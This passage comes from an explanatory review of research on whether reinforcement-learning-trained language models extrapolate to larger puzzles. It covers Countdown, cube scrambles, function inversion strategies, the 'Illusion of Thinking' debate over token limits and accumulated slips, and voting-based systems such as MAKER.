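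The figures for the largest numbers of attempts are rough. If a model solves 40.6% of graphs with 1,024 independent attempts each, doubling the attempts should on average raise this to 64.7% if all the graphs are equally hard, and to less if they aren't. The measured figure was 76.2%, so luck or some difference in the sampling must have contributed.

Wu and colleagues do not state how many vertices the graphs in ProRL's training had. Reasoning Gym's own configurations go up to 20, so graphs of that size may or may not have been in the training range. The comparison is good evidence about what the base model could already do, but it cannot be counted as a test of size extrapolation.

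Graph colouring is also not typical of the tasks in the study. The 20-vertex version was one of three Reasoning Gym tasks on which the trained model still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts. On a task about family relationships, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 14% to 84%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 100% and the trained model only 88%. Across the benchmarks combined, every model lost the ability to solve more questions after training than it gained.

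### What zero successes can establish

Suppose a model fails in all of n independent attempts at a puzzle. If its chance of success per attempt is s, the probability of this happening is (1 − s)ⁿ. The largest s that would still produce such a run of failures at least 5% of the time is

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of s is the 95% confidence upper bound. Wu and colleagues apply the exact formula to 8,192 failures and get a bound of about 0.037%.

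| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

The bound never reaches zero. A language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so no number of failures can prove that a correct answer is impossible. Researchers can only establish that the model succeeded too rarely to matter in practice.

In the Countdown results, the largest trained model failed all 32 attempts on 55% of the six-number puzzles, but its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 8.9%. It might solve many of them with a thousand attempts. The base model solved 2% of the puzzles within 32 attempts, and it too might have a low but nonzero success rate on the others.

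Pooling failures across several puzzles gives a tighter bound on the average success rate. In the experiment with withheld shapes, the base model gave 10,240 answers to the ten puzzles built from A ÷ (B + C) + D and never used that shape correctly, so its average success rate with the shape was below about 0.03%. After training on other shapes, the rate was 6%, at least 200 times as high. Training could still have increased something the base model already did extremely rarely, but the skill was in practice absent before for an ordinary user or a training algorithm that samples four answers per puzzle.

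### Deeper scrambles of a small cube

The natural measure of a Rubik's Cube puzzle's size is the number of random turns used to scramble it. Each additional turn multiplies the number of sequences a solver might have to consider. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, used a 2×2×2 cube. The language model received the cube as text, chose one turn at a time and had up to 25 turns to solve it.

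Reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on cubes scrambled with three turns only from 4% to 14%. The researchers therefore developed a method called SCOUT, in which a tiny neural network of about 10,000 parameters first learns the puzzle by trial and error. The language model then imitates the small network's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. With SCOUT, the language model solved 90% of cubes scrambled with three turns.

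Models trained on shallow scrambles then attempted deeper ones.

| Turns in training | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | – | 43% | 35% | 19% |
| 3 | – | – | 58% | 45% |

Training on deeper scrambles improved results at every greater depth. The model trained on one-turn scrambles solved all cubes at that depth but only a third of those scrambled with two turns, so it had learned little more than how to undo a single turn. The model trained on three-turn scrambles kept about half of its accuracy at five turns, an extrapolation ratio of 1.67.

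A model can also bring a cube back into its training range, because one correct turn makes a cube scrambled with four turns no harder than one scrambled with three. If the model solves three-turn cubes 90% of the time, a score of 58% on four-turn cubes means that it gets from four turns to three about 64% of the time. It would likewise get from five turns to four about 78% of the time. These estimates are rough because random turns can cancel each other out. A cube scrambled with five turns may be only three turns from solved, so the results at four and five turns also look better than they should.

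Imitation also contributed to the gains. At three turns, imitating the small network had already brought the language model to 89%, and reinforcement learning added only one point. Wang, Ma and colleagues do not give separate results for imitation on the deeper scrambles, so the model may have learned to handle four and five turns almost entirely from the small network's solutions.

### Logic grids one size larger

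*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) separates out the contribution of reinforcement learning more clearly. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on larger grids for two of them, Bridges and Undead. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges. In Undead, the player places monsters in a grid with mirrors so that the right number are visible from each edge.

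The base model solved none of the puzzles at the training sizes, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on correct solutions from a stronger model. They then used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that adjusts the probability of whole answers instead of individual tokens. The reward included partial credit for correctly filled cells. At the training sizes, single-attempt accuracy rose as follows.

| Puzzle | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
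|---|---|---|
| Bridges, 7 × 7 | 28.0% | 79.5% |
| Undead, 4 × 4 | 22.5% | 57.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved on SFT on 8 × 8 Bridges and 5 × 5 Undead at every number of attempts up to 32. Correct answers rose from 185 to 1,181 on Bridges (about six times as many) and from 38 to 324 on Undead (about eight and a half times as many), while accuracy at the training sizes less than tripled.

The constant-slip model predicts this larger relative gain on larger grids when individual steps become more reliable. Reinforcement learning could therefore have produced the result by making an existing method more reliable, without finding a new one.

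The test grids were only slightly larger than the training grids. The extrapolation ratio was 1.14 for Bridges and 1.25 for Undead by side length, or 1.31 and 1.56 by number of cells. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the learned strategies extrapolate across grid sizes, but testing on grids one size larger does not show how far they extrapolate.

### Programs and new kinds of solution

A problem can get harder because it has more numbers, vertices or cells under the same rules, or because it calls for an idea that was not needed in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming puzzles for studying both kinds of difficulty. A model writes a program, and a checker runs it on test cases.

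One group of puzzles comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned it into a new programming language so that no model could have seen solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. By the bound above, its success rate on any single puzzle could have been as high as 2.3%, but its average across all 100 was probably below 0.023%.

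Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it ended up solving all the test puzzles. Unlike in the graph-colouring result, thousands of samples from the base model contained no successes. But the test puzzles belonged to the same family as the training puzzles, so the result concerns learning a new skill, not extending it to larger puzzles.

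For that, Sun and colleagues used programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon and report its position at a given time. They trained models on some versions of the task and tested them on three kinds of change:

| Change | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Ordinary containers with few collisions | Smaller containers with frequent collisions |
| Combined skills | A rotating container or a rotating object | Both rotating at once |
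| A new kind of solution | Common types of motion | Special starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly |

The trained models improved on harder cases and combined skills, but their performance dropped as the problems became more complex. They still struggled with cases that required a new kind of solution.

In the harder cases, where collisions are more frequent, the model has to write a more accurate program, because small errors in each collision add up. The program does not have to be longer, since a correct simulation can handle any number of collisions. The computer carries out the simulation's steps, whereas a model solving a larger Countdown puzzle has to write out the steps itself.

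The tests of combined skills are closer to Countdown with withheld shapes, where the model also had to combine familiar parts in a new way. Countdown cannot test for a new kind of solution in the same sense, because puzzles of every size are solved with the same four operations, all of which a model practises on three and four numbers.

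## When a model changes its method on harder instances

A model can also fail on larger puzzles because it stops using the method that worked on smaller ones. Accuracy alone does not reveal this, because a model that follows a sound method but makes mistakes in applying it can score as low as one that has switched to guessing. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a puzzle with at least two recognisable methods and has to examine the reasoning traces as well as the answers.

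### Two ways to invert a function

Pang and Wang used function inversion in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. The model receives the code of a function f and an output y, and has to find several different digit strings x for which f(x) = y, without running the code. One function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, treating the first digit as the one after the last. Suppose y is 3122 and the puzzle asks for two solutions.

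Derivation uses the structure of the function. Successive digits differ by 3, 1, 2 and 2, and the last change leads back to the first digit, so the rises and falls must cancel out. They cancel only if the 3 and the 1 go in one direction and both 2s go in the other. Starting from 0, the digits rise to 3 and 4, fall to 2 and return to 0, which gives 0342. Starting from 1 gives 1453.

Enumeration means guessing a whole string, checking it and guessing again. Only 12 of the 10,000 four-digit strings are correct here. A search in numerical order from 0000 would reach 0342 on its 343rd guess and 1453 on its 1,454th. Pang and Wang allowed 8,192 tokens per answer, so a search that reached 1453 would have fewer than six tokens per guess.

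### What happened on harder puzzles

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 50,000 puzzles built from 18 functions, and they call the trained model Mono. The outputs had four to six digits, and each puzzle asked for two solutions. All the tests used functions absent from training, so the model had to invert new functions even in the easiest test, where the puzzles were the same size as in training. Three harder tests asked for three to six solutions, used outputs of six to ten digits, or did both. The last test used six functions whose outputs are longer or shorter than their inputs, which never happened in training. This test changes the kind of function more than the size of the puzzle, although the example Pang and Wang print from it also has a nine-digit output and asks for three solutions.

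Another language model, Gemini-3.0-Flash, classified the traces. It labelled a trace as derivation if the tested model found most of the digits by solving equations, and as enumeration if the tested model mostly guessed them. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 96 of 100 traces.

At the training sizes, Mono used derivation in 85% of its traces and scored about 90%, with partial credit for finding some of the solutions. It still scored above 80% when the only change was that puzzles required more solutions. On the other three tests, it used derivation in less than 50% of its traces, and its accuracy dropped to 6% on the functions that change length. In most failures, Mono looped through guesses until it reached the token limit.

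The labels may make the switch look larger than it is. The judge had a separate category for traces that were mostly repetition by token count, even if they began with a valid derivation, and Pang and Wang counted these as enumeration. Some of these traces may therefore be derivations that went wrong, in which case the failure came before the apparent change of method.

### Adding puzzles with a single solution

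Pang and Wang then trained a second model, Mixed, on equal numbers of the original puzzles and puzzles whose functions have exactly one solution for every output. One of these functions reverses the string and adds 1 to each digit, turning 9 into 0. If the output is 4071, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 3960, and reversing that gives 0693. Deriving the solution this way takes a few easy steps, but a random guess has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

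These extra puzzles resemble the tests less than the original ones do, because they never ask for several solutions. Mixed scored about the same as Mono at the training sizes but did much better on the functions that change length, in all three training runs.

| Run | Accuracy, Mono | Accuracy, Mixed | Derivation, Mono | Derivation, Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
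| Repeat 1 | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Repeat 2 | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Using derivation more often explains only part of this gain. Mono's derivation traces scored at most 12.5% on average in the main run, even if all its correct answers came from derivation. At that rate, Mixed would have scored about 11%, not 25%. Most of the improvement probably came from carrying out derivations better, unless Mono enumerated on the puzzles that were easiest to solve by derivation. Mixed still failed on about three quarters of these puzzles, although it almost always used the better method.

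Pang and Wang checked several other explanations. Harder training is unlikely to explain the gain, because Mixed earned lower rewards than Mono early in training but caught up and ended slightly higher. The functions with one solution are also no harder to invert, since a program can undo them one digit at a time, while a function with several solutions can force it to try different branches. Greater variety does not explain the gain either, because Mono did not improve similarly when given as many functions as Mixed, all with several solutions. When the researchers retrained both models with a new set of functions that have several solutions, Mixed again did better. However, these functions were easier and Mono's performance fell less, so the size of the effect depends on the functions.

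### Why more derivation did not always mean higher accuracy

Pang and Wang also varied the proportion of single-solution puzzles. The share of derivation rose steadily with that proportion and was highest when single-solution puzzles outnumbered the others three to one, but accuracy was highest with an even mixture.

To find out why, the researchers examined 128 puzzles on which models trained on different mixtures disagreed. The model with the most single-solution training made execution errors on 32.8% of them, compared with 24.2% for the model trained on the even mixture. It also gave too few solutions on 11.7%, probably because most of its training puzzles required only one.

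In one puzzle, the model started with a correct method but still failed. The function keeps a running total of the input's digits, retaining only the total's last digit at each step, and outputs the last digit of its square. For the output 119641, the totals can be 1, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 1, which gives the input 102189. The model set up the problem correctly and worked through the early totals, then wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly" and answered 102864 and 926844. Both answers produce the first three digits of the output correctly but fail at the fourth.

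*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes knowing a strategy from being able to carry it out. The difference may also appear on ordinary mathematics problems, which neither Mono nor Mixed had trained on. Across six benchmarks, Mixed averaged 39.8%, Mono 35.9% and the base model 35.1%. But Mono was slightly better on MATH500, where Pang and Wang found it more reliable in long mechanical calculations. These differences are weak evidence because some of the benchmarks are very small.

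### How a reward for answers can favour derivation

Pang and Wang explain the benefit of derivation in terms of information. If Y is the set of candidate answers and Y* is the set of correct ones, finding a correct answer requires

D = log(|Y| ÷ |Y*|)

bits of information, using logarithms to base 2. In the example with output 3122, 12 of 10,000 strings are correct, so D is about 9.7 bits. A model that takes T steps and chooses among b options at each can supply at most T log b bits. It therefore needs

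T log b ≥ D

Choosing one of ten digits supplies at most 3.3 bits, so the example requires at least three such choices.

This minimum is easy to meet, since even a ten-digit string requires no more than about 33 bits and the model can write thousands of tokens. Derivation and enumeration differ in how many bits each step supplies. In derivation, working out which changes are rises and which are falls reduces the 10,000 candidates to 12, which supplies all 9.7 bits. In enumeration, rejecting one wrong guess leaves 9,999 candidates and supplies about 0.00014 bits. If an extra digit multiplies the candidates by ten without adding correct answers, D grows by 3.3 bits. Derivation then has one more change to account for, while enumeration takes about ten times as long.

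The reward depends only on the final answer, so it is not obvious how training could favour the more informative steps. Let p be the chance that the model will reach a correct answer, given what it has written so far. Each token can change p, and the changes add up to the final reward (1 or 0) minus the starting value of p. Suppose p starts at 0.2, rises to 0.7 when the model sets up the right equations, to 0.9 when it chooses a suitable first digit, and to 1 when it gives a correct answer. The gains of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.8.

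Some algorithms estimate p during an answer and credit each step with the change it causes. GRPO does not estimate p and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. But steps that raise p occur more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so training reinforces them over many attempts. Pang and Wang prove that with large groups of attempts, the average GRPO update for a puzzle points in the same direction as one that credits every token separately, though their own groups had 16 attempts.

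Training favors derivation over guessing if derivation works more often on the training puzzles, whether or not it would also work on larger ones. Puzzles with a single solution should strengthen this preference because guessing almost never solves them. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar shift on Countdown, where training moved a model towards the reasoning patterns that succeeded most often. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies a simpler task, following a chain, in which a model could earn nearly full reward by wandering back and forth until it reached the end. Training still led to the direct route when enough of the examples were easy.

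Pang and Wang tested their explanation by making guessing less useful in two other ways. In one experiment, they cut the training budget from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000. In the other, they added constraints, such as forbidding 1, 3, 4 and 7 as the first digit. Both changes increased the share of derivation on the harder tests, which is consistent with their explanation. But Mixed remained the most accurate overall, although the two new models beat it on some tests.

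### Why the preference may not carry over

If training rewarded derivation, why did Mono use it less on harder puzzles? Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, suggest a possible reason, although they did not study Mono. In their mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning changes the odds of each strategy on the training problems. How far this change carries over to a new problem depends on how much the features of the problems overlap. With two strategies and one training problem, their result becomes

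new odds = original odds × (factor by which training changed the odds)ᶜ

where c is the overlap. Suppose that a base model uses derivation 30% of the time on every puzzle, and that training raises this to 85% on the training puzzles. This multiplies the odds by about 13. With an overlap of 1, the model would also use derivation 85% of the time on new puzzles. With an overlap of 0.5, the figure would be 61%, and with no overlap it would stay at 30%. A model could therefore return to its old habits on unfamiliar puzzles without having forgotten anything. The result assumes that training does not change the features themselves, which is a considerable simplification.

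In another experiment, the choice of method did seem to carry over to larger problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with only two to five steps, using their model that could work both forwards and backwards. On problems with six to nine steps, its accuracy at calculating a result, which suits working forwards, rose from 64% to 92%. Its accuracy at finding the starting number, which suits working backwards, rose only from 27% to 32%. But a model that had learned only to work backwards scored 26% on the same problems after the same training, so the first model's low score was probably due to poor execution rather than choosing the wrong method.

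### Predicting the method from internal activity

Pang and Wang also tested whether a model's internal activity could predict which method it was about to use. They recorded this activity at several points in each trace and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the judge would label the trace as derivation or enumeration. Some functions and test sets lead to enumeration more often than others, so a classifier could do well just by recognising them. For Mixed, this would give about 76% accuracy, averaged over the two labels. The researchers therefore counted only accuracy above this kind of baseline.

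For Mono, the classifier beat the baseline at the start of the trace, before the model had written anything about the function. For Mixed, it beat the baseline only after the part of the trace that goes through the function. Pang and Wang suggest that Mono may begin with a method already selected, while Mixed takes more account of the puzzle.

Mono has already processed the whole prompt, including the function's code, by the start of its trace. The baseline also doesn't account for output length or the number of solutions required, which vary within some of the test sets. The classifier may only be detecting that a puzzle is large, and large puzzles may end in loops more often whatever method the model starts with.

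Even a sound prediction would not prove that the model had settled on a method. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong candidate in its reasoning. One classifier identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, but another, trained to identify the final answer, was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and classifier, the final answer was easier to identify than the next candidate. A classifier's success at a given point therefore depends on the setting, and it may reflect the text the model is about to write more than any lasting choice.

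### What it means to have learned the algorithm

The evidence for a change of method comes from one family of puzzles and mainly from one base model. Pang and Wang chose that model because the effect was visible in it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 27% at the training sizes, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 training steps, which left little to study. It is therefore unclear how often other models switch methods.

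The traces may also misrepresent how the models reached their answers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate correct solutions to arithmetic word problems, then checked the models' traces with a program. Within the training range, nearly all correct answers had valid traces. On the longest test problems, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. Reinforcement learning might produce different results, but a trace that looks like a derivation does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

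Suppose, though, that Mono could derive the answers to larger puzzles but often didn't. Whether it has learned the algorithm then depends on whether learning an algorithm includes learning when to use it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, which a model can have even when it performs badly. They cite small transformers that had developed a general mechanism for modular addition, but memorised answers still interfered with it. By that definition, Mono could be competent at derivation and still lack a general procedure for solving the puzzles, because its overall behaviour includes the choice of method and does not give correct answers at every size.

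A model that already has a method may only need to learn when to use it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found evidence that reinforcement learning mostly teaches this timing. They had base models write the text, but used a trained model to determine when to steer the base models' internal activity towards a particular kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. On mathematics benchmarks, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base models and models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap for models trained by imitation. They did not test whether the timing carries over to larger problems.

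An experimenter can test for an unused ability by writing the beginning of the model's answer. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, did this with a model they had taught to respond in two roles. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the opposite. Starting the answer with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob" showed what the model could do in each role. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions only. Its accuracy on B questions, which differed from A questions only in their label, fell from 40% to zero because it almost always answered as Alice and could answer B questions only as Bob.

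A similar test would give Mono the first lines of a derivation for a ten-digit puzzle. If Mono then finished correctly, its problem would be how it chooses a method. If it still failed, the method itself would not extend to ten digits. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a comparable failure in released reasoning models, whose accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about the same puzzle size whether or not the prompt contained the algorithm. Mono would probably show both problems on functions that change length, since Mixed used derivation on almost all of those puzzles and still scored only 25%.

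## Token limits and accumulated slips as rival explanations of collapse

A model that fails on a large puzzle even with the algorithm in its prompt may lack a general procedure, but it may also have run out of tokens or made one mistake among hundreds of correct moves. Researchers argued about these explanations for much of 2025, after Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June.

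### What the Apple researchers found

The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack. A program checked every move.

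The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning traces, and also tested o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, models without traces did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on the largest.

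The traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then shortened near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though most of the token budget was unused. The shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini and least in Claude. The researchers took it as a sign of a basic limit and concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

### Which objections hold for which puzzle

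In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. Claude Opus wrote most of this reply, according to the acknowledgments. The reply's objections apply to different puzzles and sizes.

| Puzzle | Objection | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | The list of moves is longer than the token budget | From 13 disks, but most models failed before nine |
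| River Crossing | The puzzle has no solution | From six pairs, but most models already failed with three |
| Blocks World | The prompt asks for the shortest solution, which is harder to find than just any solution | Plausible, but Lawsen did not test it |
| Checkers Jumping | None | Models failed with four pieces a side, which takes 24 moves |

Lawsen assumed that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes ten tokens. At that rate, the answer for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the token budget, but the answer for 13 takes about 82,000 and exceeds it. The Apple researchers later dropped all sizes above 12. The budget cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, however, because that solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, citing an answer in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making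 this too long".

Token limits would explain lists of moves that are correct but unfinished. The Apple researchers instead found wrong moves early in the lists. The first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with ten.

The River Crossing objection is correct. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the original experiment marked models as wrong on impossible tasks. The revised paper includes only smaller puzzles. However, most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

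Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Writing out that solution would take about 330,000 tokens. The models nearly always produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. The Apple researchers replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that using a tool does not show whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

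A model that writes a correct program shows that it can state a general method, but the computer executes it. The Apple researchers had in effect conceded that models could state the method when they put it in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same sizes as before. Both results suggest that the models had trouble executing a method, whether or not they could have found it themselves.

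### Reruns with Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so no answer came close to the token limit. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. But even with smaller requests, a model has to get every move right, and to solve eight disks half the time it must make fewer than about three errors per thousand moves.

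In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory. They did worse and struggled with as few as four disks. In most runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing. Neither a token limit nor an illegal move explains this failure. The copies seem to have lost track of which part of the solution they were working on.

The results for River Crossing were very different. On solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, while the hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. This is because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so every actor stays with the right agent. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and far fewer sequences are safe.

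Gemini also had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles, even at the size where the models the Apple researchers tested mostly failed. That failure was therefore specific to those models, and the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

### How well slips explain the Tower of Hanoi

A constant slip rate does not fit the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. A slip rate of 0.1% per move would give 97% accuracy with five disks, but the first error with ten disks would then usually come hundreds of moves in. It came around move 100, which implies a rate closer to 1%, and that rate would lower accuracy with five disks to 73%. Claude also failed sooner with 12 disks than with ten, before move 50. The model must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles.

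Models may slip more often on large puzzles partly because they change their method. Lawsen notes that on these puzzles they tend to skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list of moves. They then have to keep track of every disk without writing down where it is. If this change raises the slip rate, the two explanations of collapse are hard to separate.

The Apple researchers tested one possible source of slips, random token choice, by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token. The model then solved no eight-disk puzzles, whereas with random choice it had solved 18.2% of them and failed completely at nine disks. Random choice is therefore not the main cause of the collapse. But the most likely token can also be wrong, so the test does not rule out slips in general.

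*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests models on the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, so the number of moves varies while the size of the puzzle stays fixed. The disks have random labels instead of numbers in order of size, so a model cannot recite a solution it has seen. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the decline matched a formula for how small random errors accumulate. This is good evidence that length alone can produce a collapse, although a shortcut that occasionally fails could produce a similar curve.

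In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, answering without a reasoning trace, got the first 22 moves of the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi right. On move 23 it moved disk 5, although the shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move. It continued with invalid moves, and at move 63 its output described the puzzle as finished. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven disks and 63 for six.

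### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues argue that many supposed reasoning failures are execution failures. They point out that the models in the Apple experiments often followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. In another version of their word-and-number task, they gave a model all the words at once and looked for the longest list whose numbers it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the slip rate implied by that length if every addition is equally hard.

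| Model | Longest list | Implied slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers without a reasoning trace, while DeepSeek-R1 added more than 100 with one. These figures do not transfer to other puzzles, because a model can add numbers in separate groups and combine the totals, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position before it.

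In the version with one word per turn, earlier errors tended to cause new ones, and this effect is separate from the length of the text. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained only correct answers, but inserted errors made them less accurate too. Asking a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from its context helped.

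The tendency of earlier errors to make later ones more likely cannot explain a model's first error. If one wrong move ruins the answer to a puzzle, the attempt has failed before that error can cause others. The effect matters when the model can still recover. A model may correct a mistake in its reasoning trace, but the mistake stays in the text and may make others more likely. The stable accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models does not rule this out, because the system had deleted their earlier traces.

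### Graphs that fit within the budget

Rameshkumar and colleagues chose a task whose answer stays short enough that token limits matter little. The model receives a shuffled list of connections between numbered nodes and must find a path from one node to another. With two or more branches at the start, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly to around zero as the lookahead grew. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, this happened at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner with more branches. The larger o3, which the researchers tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths with two branches and none with more.

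R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits. As in the Apple experiments, they also tended to write less as the problems became harder.

Accuracy fell even on chains, where a model only has to find the next connection in the list. But when the researchers listed a chain's connections in order, all the models were nearly perfect. The number of steps was the same, so the difficulty lay in finding each connection in a long, shuffled list.

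The researchers also read R1's traces for graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. In 15 of 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a connection it needed. In five, it had missed one of the branches at the start. After such a slip, it usually searched the wrong branch correctly and came to a consistent but false conclusion.

Slips of this kind can make accuracy drop abruptly as graphs grow, because a larger graph means more lookups and a longer list to search each time. Suppose a model solves 90% of chains with 100 steps. At a constant slip rate, it would solve 81% of chains with 200 steps and 66% with 400. If the slip rate grows in proportion to the length of the list, it would solve only 66% and 19%. An abrupt drop is therefore weaker evidence for a size-bound heuristic when each step also becomes harder.

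The researchers turned the same graphs into logic problems in ordinary language and asked only for the next step of the proof. Accuracy collapsed sooner, mostly at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It levelled off near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, the same as guessing.

### A million moves without an error

If slips are the main obstacle in the Tower of Hanoi, a system that catches them should be able to solve much larger puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes such a system, MAKER, which solved the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves.

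MAKER uses a separate language model call for each move. It collects several answers and accepts one as soon as it is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that show signs of trouble before they count as votes.

Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case for voting. The chance of accepting the wrong move is then

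1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ)

A model that is right 99% of the time would have the following results over the whole puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 107 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only about four answers per move on average. Voting works this well because each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely.

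Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gets a move right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes would lower the chance of accepting the right move to about 16%. This is why voting did not prevent failure on the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles that Pushkin and Abbé tested.

The million-move solution is good evidence that the difficulty of a single move in the Tower of Hanoi hardly depends on the number of disks. It is not evidence that one model can solve 20 disks unaided, because people decided how to split the task, and software around the model passed on the position and counted the votes. No call had to keep track of more than one step, as a model must when it solves a large puzzle alone.

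### Why training at one budget may not prepare a model for a longer one

A larger token budget at test time does not help a model that has never learned to use it. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why ordinary reinforcement learning can fail to teach this.

Training rewards only answers finished within the token budget. If the budget is 16,000 tokens, a sound search that needs 20,000 earns nothing, while a guess made after 15,000 is sometimes right and earns the reward. Training therefore favours finishing early. Nearly all traces from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the researchers' base model, ended within 16,000 tokens, even on hard competition problems.

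The other reason is that a model that does continue must work from a longer text than any it produced in training, and its writing often becomes repetitive. With earlier methods for training models to use longer outputs, improvement stopped at about three or four times the training budget. Training at the full test length would avoid the problem, but the compute required rises steeply with length, and harder problems might need even longer outputs.

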